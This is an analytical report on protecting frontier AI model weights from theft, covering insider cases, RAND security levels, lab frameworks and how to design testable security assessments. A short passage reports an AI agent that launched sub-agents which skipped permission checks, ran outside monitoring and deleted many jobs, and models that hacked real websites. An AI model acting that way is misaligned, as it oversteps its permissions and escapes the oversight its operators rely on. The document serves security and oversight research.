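Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding's defence, but it reflects poorly on Google's controls, because a careful thief with professional help would presumably have done better. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes application would not have worked for terabytes of weights, and a transfer that large would be much easier to notice. The case is good evidence that a well-equipped company can overlook an insider for a long time, but weak evidence about whether the insider could have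 taken a model.

In a more recent case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 after the company found a hidden recorder in a conference room used for highly confidential meetings (Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said he had planted the device only a few days earlier (Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026), relaying CNBC). He has been charged but not convicted, and a court has ordered him to stay in custody (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*).

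If OpenAI's account is right, it noticed this device far sooner than Google noticed Ding's uploads. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, and this case suggests why they are needed. But nobody knows how many recorders a lab has missed, and a recorder in a meeting room does not give anyone access to weights.

### Whether mature insider programmes work

An insider-threat programme combines staff vetting, monitoring, a way for colleagues to report concerns, and a team that investigates. Such programmes have their own maturity schemes. The US government set minimum standards for its agencies in 2012, after Chelsea Manning gave classified files to WikiLeaks. Its National Insider Threat Task Force published a maturity framework in 2018. The CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University publishes a guide to good practice and evaluates organisations' programmes.

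There is very little public evidence that a more mature programme leads to fewer or smaller losses. The task force's framework describes what an advanced programme should do, but does not compare losses between agencies with more and less advanced programmes. CERT bases its advice on a large collection of real incidents. The collection is useful for learning how insiders behave, but it leaves out organisations that had no incidents, so it can't show which programmes prevented theft.

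The closest statistical evidence is discouraging, because Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious insider breaches at hospitals. But they did not examine dedicated insider programmes, and malicious insider breaches are rare enough that they could have missed a real effect. If better programmes cut the yearly rate of serious insider theft from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a study would need about 4,700 organisation-years per group to detect the difference, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

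CERT's case research is still useful for designing controls. It found that most employees who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within about a month of resigning, so CERT advises employers to examine departing employees' recent activity. Ding partly fits this pattern. He resigned 24 days after the December upload, which Google caught. But he had taken the first 500 or more files seven to 19 months before he resigned, so a search of only his last month's activity would have missed them all.

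Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights has a more predictable effect than raising a programme's maturity. RAND calls this reduction a critical part of protecting against insiders. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 150 authorised people, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 per cent. With 15 people, it is about 1.5 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is invented, but the roughly tenfold reduction holds for any small figure, provided the remaining people are no more likely to steal. A spy agency might concentrate on those 15, which would reduce the benefit. But an assessor can count the authorised people and check the count against the system's records.

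### One class for insiders and criminals

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 benchmark requires defenses against both. This rule is cautious and avoids the need for a separate scale for every kind of attacker.

RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. In 2021, Storm-0558 used a captured login token to pass as a Microsoft employee. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and it captured the token after Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network without noticing the compromise. Strictly limiting the engineer's access would also have limited the group's.

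A single security level or average score can hide which attackers a lab fails to stop. Suppose one lab stops 95 per cent of criminal hacking operations but only 40 per cent of insiders, while a second lab has the opposite record. Under RAND's rule neither qualifies for SL3, so both would report SL2. An assessor who averaged each lab's two percentages would also give them identical scores.

The two labs' risks could be very different. If each lab faces three independent hacking operations and one insider, the first lab has about a 66 per cent chance of losing its weights (1 − 0.95³ × 0.40) and the second about 94 per cent (1 − 0.40³ × 0.95). If each faces one hacking operation and three insiders, the figures swap. A buyer or regulator who sees only "SL2" cannot tell which lab is safer or what either should fix.

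A lab could also claim SL3 without meeting it. Defenses against outside hacking are easier to test than defenses against insider theft, so a lab that had repelled several professional red teams might sincerely believe it had reached SL3 even if its insider measures existed only in a policy document.

RAND's feasibility scores contain the same mixture, because each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. The score of 4 for finding zero-days presumably reflects a skilled hacking group and is almost useless for judging what an angry researcher could do. Scores for attacks that start with legitimate access presumably reflect the researcher, so they are almost useless for judging the hacking group.

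The grouping affects the higher levels too. RAND's classes are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 or SL5 should also stop everyone in OC3. The thefts from classified environments suggest that this does not happen automatically. Shielded rooms and separate networks make theft much harder for a foreign hacker, but an administrator who works inside them is already past those barriers. Reporting separate results for outsiders and insiders at every level would show this gap while keeping RAND's scale.

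### The case for high tiers

Failures at well-protected organisations get far more attention than years without a theft. An agency that stops a foreign intelligence service usually keeps quiet to avoid revealing how it detected the intrusion. Published cases therefore make high tiers look worse than they are. Undetected thefts have the opposite effect. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

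Isolation seems to make state operations harder. The State Department said that the 2023 intruders had taken unclassified email but had not got into its classified systems, which run on separate networks. This fits the view that isolation works, although the stolen key would not have opened those systems anyway and the group may have used other methods against them. A better example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant and that researchers discovered in 2010. Natanz was cut off from the internet, so the attackers needed a way to carry the worm inside, and they used several zero-days. Isolation did not prevent the damage, but it meant that almost no one except a few states could have carried out the attack.

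Stuxnet only had to get in, but a thief of model weights also has to get a very large amount of data out, which is harder from an isolated network unless someone carries it. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed the 17 known sets of malicious software built to reach isolated networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. If that is typical, a lab that isolates its weights and strictly controls removable drives blocks the main known route. The CIA unit that lost Vault 7 lacked effective controls on such drives. ESET could count only the tools that someone had discovered, though, and the most capable states may have others.

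Good defences can also force a state to use methods that are easier to notice. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's network pushed the group onto cruder infrastructure that investigators could identify more easily. As soon as Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, the group turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Staff and security teams have a chance to notice phishing, whereas the mail server had accepted the forged tokens as valid. The Cyber Safety Review Board got both accounts from Microsoft, which had an interest in showing that its countermeasures worked.

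The extra cost may deter states less than it seems to. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs much less than building the capability from nothing. A defence that would cost a new attacker $10 million to beat might cost an established agency a small fraction of that. The defence would still stop criminal groups, and it might lead the agency to save its best tools for other targets. But the most advanced models may be valuable enough for a state to use those tools to steal them.

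The strongest argument that high tiers protect against insiders is that very few of the people cleared for Top Secret information have been caught stealing it. Well over a million Americans are eligible for access. If 100 of them had committed a major theft in the past decade, far more than the handful of famous cases, the rate would be about one theft per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, a lab with 150 authorised people would expect one theft in roughly 670 years.

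The true risk at a lab is probably much higher. Most people with clearances never have access to anything as valuable as a frontier model, and foreign agencies can't put as much effort into recruiting each of them as they can for each lab employee. The government can also vet its staff more thoroughly than a lab can and threaten them with heavier punishment. Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison, and Schulte to 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes, while Ding received less than one year. A lab that copies the buildings and networks of a classified facility therefore gets only part of that facility's protection.

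## Judging the levels claimed for AI labs

Frontier AI labs publish policies describing how they will protect a model once it becomes dangerous enough, but most do not claim a RAND Security Level. Outsiders estimate which level that protection reaches by translating the lab's terms into RAND's, and they can get this wrong even when everyone is honest.

### What the developers promise

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability: SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets, not claims about what the company has achieved. SL2 looks low for a model that could help build a biological weapon, because RAND puts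 well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, a category of attacker that SL2 isn't meant to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard when a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology. The framework describes kinds of controls, such as restricted access and layered defences, but it doesn't specify a RAND level or a class of attacker, so a reader can't tell whether the standard is meant to stop a criminal group or an intelligence service.

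xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 names an attacker but no level. It describes the company's security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. That could mean anything from a lone hobbyist to a crime syndicate with $1 million, and it's unclear whether a dishonest employee counts.

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to restrict access to dangerous models and protect them from hacking and theft. For the most dangerous class, it promises only what is technically feasible and commercially practical. A company could keep that promise with weak security if stronger measures cost too much.

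| Developer | RAND level named | Attacker named | Outside check on weight security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Only through the RAND levels | None named in the framework |
| OpenAI | None | None | Promises third-party audits; press reports of a review in December 2026 |
| Anthropic | None; uses its own ASL-3 | Yes, with a list of exclusions | RAND, without internal access, according to Anthropic |
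| xAI | None | "Non-state actor" | None named in the framework |
| Meta | None | None | None named in the framework |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades the same companies from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The index covers six broad areas, such as risk assessment and governance, but weight security is not one of them. A company could raise its grade by publishing better safety plans without making its weights any harder to steal.

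*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. The hiring suggests that both companies take the threat seriously, but new staff need time to change how a company works.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company first applied ASL-3, the third level, in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, and said it had put more than 100 security controls in place. The policy then in force set a goal and listed required practices. It also called for independent validation of the company's threat modelling, sampled audits of its controls, and testing by expert red teams.

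Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in 2026, keeps the goal but drops the list. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company found the lists "overly rigid". Anthropic now aims for ASL-3 models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", so the tier is defined purely by the attackers it is meant to stop. Anthropic can replace an outdated control without rewriting its policy, but an auditor has fewer specific requirements to check.

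The February report excludes three groups from "most attackers":

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack methods or a compromised insider
- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks out of zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An ordinary researcher with no training in espionage could qualify, though most readers would probably take the term to mean a trained spy. Anthropic says that defending against these insiders and against capable states would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

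RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a researcher who already has access to the weights from stealing them, but ASL-3 does not cover that threat. A lab could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still be at SL2 on RAND's scale, which is easy to miss because both levels are numbered 3.

The exclusion also shows in the six categories Anthropic uses to analyse attacks: compromised devices, supply chains, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation and data exfiltration. Anthropic has no separate category for human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion, which is one of RAND's nine categories.

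At least three of the ten controls described in Anthropic's February report would still make it harder for an insider to steal the weights. A second employee must approve requests to reach the weights, the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Most of the others, such as hardware login keys and hourly re-authentication, mainly stop an outsider who has stolen a password or infected a laptop.

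Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its second Risk Report, published in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its admission about itself is more credible, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

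The August report lists the same ten kinds of control, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. If the six were a random selection, the chance that all three controls that hinder insiders were free of caveats would be only one in 30. The redactions are understandable, since a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, but they mean that the list is not evidence of ten complete controls.

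Anthropic also expects protection to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies. Attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders are maturing. And as Anthropic gets better at blocking misuse and distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, since it is one of the few remaining ways to use the model without safeguards.

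Outsiders have examined parts of the August report, but apparently not this part. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but did not. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed two other sections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report's text, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

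Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the company's models had plausibly crossed one of its early warning thresholds. Neither review set out to judge whether someone could steal the weights, but METR's shows that a reviewer with access can publicly disagree with the company on an important point.

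### Whether cloud staff are insiders

Anthropic has committed to protecting its weights from corporate espionage, but it also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have AI businesses of their own. Its definition of an insider led to a public argument over whether it was keeping that commitment.

In late 2025, a critic argued online that some employees of these companies could probably get at the weights, because they control the buildings and machines where the models run. An espionage team inside one of the companies could use those employees. If so, the critic wrote, Anthropic either was not protecting its weights from corporate espionage or was counting another company's staff as "sophisticated insiders". The policy did not make it obvious that this exclusion covered people who clearly worked outside Anthropic and had different interests. The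 critic thought hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive.

Anthropic's head of security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for partners. The wording of the policy also helps Anthropic, because it defines insiders by their access without mentioning their employer. A technician at a cloud company who can request access to a machine that processes weights fits the definition, just as an Anthropic engineer does.

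Someone with authorised access to a model's weights may be allowed to do only certain things with them. A technician might be allowed to restart a server that runs the model but not to copy the weights to a new machine or work on them without logging. The critic accepted that it makes sense to call such unpermitted actions a breach, even when the person has some authorised access, and expressed some sympathy for how hard it is to get these rules right.

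Anthropic's reading fits the text, so I would not call the commitment broken on the published evidence.

But it makes the promise about corporate espionage much narrower, because a company could recruit one person with access, and the policy excludes that kind of attacker. RAND's SL3 has no such exception.

The number of people with access matters as well as the definition. At the previous section's invented risk of 0.1 per cent a year for each authorised person, 300 people would mean about a 26 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year. Most cloud staff probably have far less opportunity to steal weights than that risk implies, particularly if the weights stay encrypted on the machines they handle. A count of the people at each provider who could read or copy unencrypted weights would settle much of the dispute, but neither side published one.

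### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, and the contractors could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

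According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. It contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no model weights or customer data.

The incident does not refute a claim that Anthropic protects its weights at a given level. The contractors could query the model but not copy it, and Anthropic could cut off their access. The key also worked through a vendor's environment, which may have had little in common with the systems that store the weights.

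The incident does provide some evidence about detection. Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but the access had already lasted two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only when someone else pointed it out. A thief who had copied weights during that time would have finished before the response began.

Two weeks is also long enough for a serious attempt at distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and they improve the copying model. One request every two minutes for 14 days would produce 10,080. There is no sign that the contractors tried this, but RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors, so the incident has some bearing on RAND's scale.

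Other incidents at Anthropic raise similar doubts about detection. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because of the deletions. Copying weights deletes nothing, so staff could not detect a theft the same way.

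Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three of those cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. These failures were in monitoring AI models, and the systems that guard weights may detect problems better. But they are a reason to ask for test results before relying on "automated anomaly detection", one of the ten controls Anthropic lists.

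Besides the September 2026 break-in by Hacktron's researchers, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic's incidents are better documented partly because it publishes long reports about them, so counting published incidents would penalise it for its openness.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

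On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's account of the report, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Other outlets give slightly different versions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also has "at or just below", and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), in Hebrew, has level 3 or slightly below it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the companies "below" level 3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the article. "At or just below" is the most likely original wording, since most of the accounts use it or something close.

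RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3, so a lab "just below" SL3 is formally at SL2, which doesn't imply protection against crime syndicates or insiders. Several accounts nevertheless describe both companies as able to keep out criminals. The rating doesn't support that claim, though it may be true of a lab that lacks only a few insider measures.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains better and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why a company might put them off. Rosen also argued that the companies would benefit from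 classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, because an outsider can't check whether a second employee reviews each access request or how many people can reach the weights. The assessment was shallower than the Pentagon's document reviews of its contractors, which at least use the contractors' own records.

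Lack of access may have led RAND to underrate Anthropic's security by overlooking good controls that Anthropic keeps secret, or to overrate it by assuming that published controls work better than they do. This matters little for the conclusion about state attackers, because Anthropic's own August report reached the same one.

The people involved are also not fully independent of one another. RAND wrote the scale and, by Anthropic's account, also assessed the company against it. RAND's 2024 report thanks both Neuberger and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, for their contributions. These ties don't make the rating wrong, and Clinton's involvement makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the scale. But agreement among people who helped develop the same framework is weaker confirmation than agreement among people who worked independently. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier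 companies at roughly SL3, but it may rely on much the same information.

### Working through "this lab is at SL3"

Suppose a reader wants to know how far to believe the more favourable version of the December report, that a lab is at SL3. The calculation below uses invented probabilities, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab meets SL3, then hears that it has been rated SL3. The reader first assumes that the rating came from an independent assessor who had full access and tested the defences. If such an assessor is ten times as likely to award SL3 to a lab that meets it as to one that does not, the rating raises the reader's confidence to 10/11, or 91 per cent. The reader then asks six questions.

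| Question | Answer in the December accounts | Confidence that the lab is at SL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which assessor? | RAND, by Anthropic's account | 91% |
| What tests? | None reported | 80% |
| What access? | None to internal systems, by Anthropic's account | 67% |
| What date? | Not given | 60% |
| Which assets? | The lab as a whole, with no list of systems | 54% |
| Which attackers? | Criminals; insiders unclear | 27% |

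RAND does not appear to have the usual conflict of interest of an auditor that needs the lab's approval to win its next contract, so the first answer does not change the reader's confidence.

Without tests, the assessor has to judge defences by their design. The reader now assumes that the assessor is only four times as likely to give SL3 to a lab that deserves it as to one that doesn't, which lowers confidence in the rating to 80 per cent. This reduction may be too small, because CISA's red team went unnoticed for months at an organisation that looked mature.

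An assessor without access can't confirm that the controls exist as described. If such an assessor is only twice as likely to give SL3 to a deserving lab as to an undeserving one, the reader's confidence that the lab deserves the rating falls to 67 per cent, just 17 points above the starting guess of 50 per cent.

A rating that was right in early 2026 could have been wrong by the end of the year, because AI attackers improved so quickly, as AISI's simulated networks showed. The reader allows a 10 per cent chance of this, which leaves 60 per cent.

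The reader also doesn't know which copies of the weights the assessors considered. EconoTimes points out that the rating applies to labs, not particular models. The rating might cover the main training systems but not the copies at cloud providers. Allowing a 10 per cent chance that some other copy has weaker protection reduces confidence to 54 per cent.

The last question makes the biggest difference, because SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal hackers. Giving the insider defences an even chance halves confidence to 27 per cent. An even chance is too generous for Anthropic, which says it has not achieved protection against people with access to the systems that process weights. A 10 per cent chance lowers confidence to about 5 per cent.

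Confidence is much higher, at 60 per cent, in the narrower claim that criminal hackers would probably fail to take the weights from the lab's main systems today, because the last two reductions don't apply. That is still not high, and new evidence can change it a lot. If a break-in like Hacktron's is twice as likely at a lab that can't stop criminal groups as at one that can, the figure for OpenAI would fall to about 43 per cent. The researchers' success counts as evidence whether or not they reached the weights, but a successful theft of weights would be much stronger evidence.

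Readers can be much more confident that neither lab is at SL4. The people who described the reviews to the *Financial Times* put both companies at least one level lower, and Rosen agreed. Anthropic also says it is not at SL4. RAND's lack of access matters less here, because the rating would be wrong by a whole level only if a company were hiding a very large security programme. The reports therefore give a government a usable answer about whether a hostile state could steal these models, but a customer worried about criminals or dishonest employees can do little more than guess.

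## Designing an assessment that would predict protection

The December reports about OpenAI and Anthropic gave a level, but no tests, no date and no list of systems. An assessor has to supply all of these if later events are to confirm or refute a rating. The work takes five steps:

1. Write the claim, naming the asset, the attacker, the period and the assessor's confidence.
2. Rate each route to the weights separately and report the weakest.
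3. Attack the system and measure what happens.
4. Record the claim and the results where the lab can't change them later.
5. Set a date on which the rating expires.

A lab can do much of this itself, but an outsider should choose the testers and hold the record.

### Writing a claim that can fail

"This lab is at SL3" is too vague to check. A testable version, with invented details, might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, no group of up to ten professionals spending up to $1 million, and no single employee or contractor, will copy the weights of Model X from any of the 14 systems listed in the annex. The assessor is 90 per cent confident in this forecast.

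The annex should include backups and any copies at cloud providers or customers' sites. If the assessor later finds a system that holds the weights but is not in the annex, the claim is void.

The 90 per cent combines estimates of how many serious operations to expect and how likely each is to succeed, and the assessor should state both. For example, the assessor might expect three operations in the six months and give each a 3 per cent chance of success. The chance of no theft is then 0.97³, or about 91 per cent. If someone steals the weights, investigators can ask whether the assessor overestimated the lab's defences or underestimated the number of operations.

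Stating a confidence also lets others grade the assessor. About one in ten claims made with 90 per cent confidence should fail, so one theft does not refute such a claim. With so few labs, checking that failure rate would take decades, so the assessor should also make predictions that testers can check within months, such as the chance that a red team will get through each route. Testing nine routes at each of five labs twice a year would check 90 predictions annually. If testers got through 40 per cent of the routes where the assessor had predicted a 10 per cent chance of success, the assessor's ratings would be far too generous.

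### Rating each route

RAND's nine categories of attack are a reasonable starting list. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. Their example is a company that protects its public interface well, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leaves its weight storage comparatively exposed.

The assessor should rate each route's protection against outsiders and insiders separately, and mark any route that nobody tested as "untested". If the report omitted untested routes, a lab would have a reason to leave its weakest ones untested. The headline rating should be that of the weakest route, but the full report should include every rating, because an attacker can try several routes.

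### Attacking a stand-in file

A red team should not try to steal the real weights, because a successful test would create another copy that could be stolen. It can instead try to steal a file of random numbers with the same size, storage and access rules as the weights. Size matters because a one-gigabyte file could get through a transfer limit that would stop a terabyte. Unlike random numbers, real weights may compress somewhat, so the testers should also estimate how much time a thief could save by compressing them.

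Legitimate programs should also read the stand-in routinely. Otherwise, any access to it will look suspicious, and the lab's detection rate will be higher than it would be for the real weights.

Four measures could provide evidence for a lab's maturity level. Each can be misleading, and a lab could improve its results on any of them without becoming more secure.

| Measure | What it misses | How a lab could game it |
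| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attempts that remove the stand-in, and the time each takes | Attackers who are more able or patient than the testers; methods that the rules forbid | Guard the stand-in better than the weights; hire weak testers; put the easiest routes off limits |
| Share of attempts that defenders detect | Quieter attackers | Warn the security team; flag everything unusual during the test |
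| Number of people and machines able to reach the weights | How easily someone could bribe or trick each person | Use shared accounts; leave out administrators who can grant themselves access |
| Time to notice an intruder and revoke access | Intrusions that nobody notices | Start the clock at the first alert; report only the typical case |

An assessor can make most of these tricks harder. The assessor should choose at random which real storage system will hold the stand-in, then check that the system's settings match those of neighbouring systems. The testers should have a record of breaking into comparable organisations.

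When testing detection, the assessor should count false alarms and credit defenders only if they started to respond before the file had left. A detection rate based on a few attempts is imprecise. If defenders notice 12 of 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36 to 81 per cent.

The count of people should include everyone who could reach the weights without a second person's approval, even if they are not on the official list. It should also cover the whole period, because a lab with 15 authorised people at any one time could have 60 over a year if they rotate. Software accounts and AI agents belong in the count of machines.

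The time a lab takes to revoke access is useful mainly when compared with the time a thief needs to copy the weights. At 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours. A lab that removes the intruder within four hours of the start of copying loses about 14 per cent of the file, probably too little to run the model. A lab that takes two weeks gives the intruder enough time to copy the whole file 12 times. The assessor should measure the time from the intruder's first action. For the contractors who used Mythos Preview, the result would have been about two weeks instead of 90 minutes.

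An average removal time can hide the one intrusion in which the weights are stolen. If a lab removes nine intruders within two hours, but a tenth steals the weights and is removed only after three weeks, the lab's median removal time is still excellent.

### What a clean record can support

If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

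p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 143 | 2.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty attempts would be an unusually thorough programme for human testers, but even if all of them failed, the result would only weakly support a claim about a whole period. If a lab faces five serious operations and each has a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of losing the weights is 39 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the chance of loss across all five is below 10 per cent, the lab would need 143 attempts, all of them failures.

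If one of 30 attempts succeeds instead of none, the upper confidence limit on the success rate rises from 9.5 to about 15 per cent. That doesn't justify abandoning the programme, especially if the lab then fixes the flaw. After the fix, the count for that route has to start again because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

The attempts also have to be independent and equally capable. Ten attempts by one team with the same tools may provide little more information than two or three. Repeating attempts with AI attackers is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, and at that price 143 runs would cost about $24,000. But a weakness in that model's approach would affect every run, so assessors should vary the models, starting points and goals.

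Testing layers separately can take far fewer attempts than testing complete attacks. Suppose a thief has to beat both a login system and a limit on outgoing data. Testers make 30 attempts on the login system, then start from inside the network and make 30 attempts on the data limit. If all 60 fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident for each layer that an attack's chance of success is below 9.5 per cent. The chance of beating both is then below about 0.9 per cent, but confidence in that figure is only at least 90 per cent because either estimate could be wrong. With complete attacks alone, the same conclusion would take about 250 attempts, all of them failures. This advantage disappears if the two layers can fail together, so the assessor has to check for that first.

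Time limits weaken the result too. If every attempt stops after three months, 30 failures show only that attackers of that kind rarely succeed within three months. If the risk stays constant from month to month, an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the chance of success in three months becomes 33 per cent over a year, which is how long RAND's largest OC4 operations last.

### Why SL4 and SL5 need government teams

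Failed attempts by a commercial red team, however many, can't show how a lab would fare against an intelligence service, because the calculation covers only attackers as capable as the testers. A private firm generally has no access to a state's stock of zero-days and can't lawfully intercept an engineer's communications. If those methods would work, a state could succeed on its first attempt even after the firm had failed 299 times.

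Government teams can use some of these methods, which is why Nevo wants US agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter. But even they could not run enough complete operations to estimate the success rate against SL4 convincingly. The largest operation in RAND's OC4 category costs $10 million, so ten would cost $100 million, and if all ten failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A full-scale OC5 operation could cost $1 billion. Government teams would therefore have to test layers of defence separately and start some exercises from inside the network.

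Some existing proposals would provide part of such an assessment. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its voluntary industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres, to help them detect and analyse threats. They also propose that CISA and the NSA use AI systems to run more penetration tests and red-team exercises on federal networks. Extending those tests and exercises to AI labs would make them much more relevant to SL4.

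A government team has its own conflicts of interest. An agency may not want to reveal a valuable zero-day by using it in a test, or to tell the lab about a flaw that the agency could exploit elsewhere. The lab's foreign customers may also doubt a secret result. The public version of the result should at least state how many attempts the team made, how long they lasted and which kinds of method the team left out.

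### Recording the result and setting an expiry date

Before testing begins, the assessor should give the claim, the predictions and the test plan to an outside body. If the details are secret, the assessor can publish a cryptographic hash of the document containing them, which is a short string computed from its text. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

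The record should also list what would count against the rating, including theft by a covered attacker, an unlisted copy of the weights, or a badly wrong count of authorised people. Without this list, a lab can explain away each failure as outside the scope of the claim.

Six months seems a sensible maximum lifetime for a rating that depends on attackers' skill. By AISI's faster estimate, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's general security, every six or twelve months, and continuously monitoring settings that change quickly. They also propose "live certification", where a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and becomes invalid when one of them changes. A rating for weight security should be reviewed before it expires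 if the company adds a cloud provider, gives researchers a new way to reach the weights or suffers a serious intrusion.

### Grading the audit as well as the lab

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a lab is only at SL2, so a reader needs to know both levels.

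| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What it can't detect | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; staff interviews, sample logs, records of decisions | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
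| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

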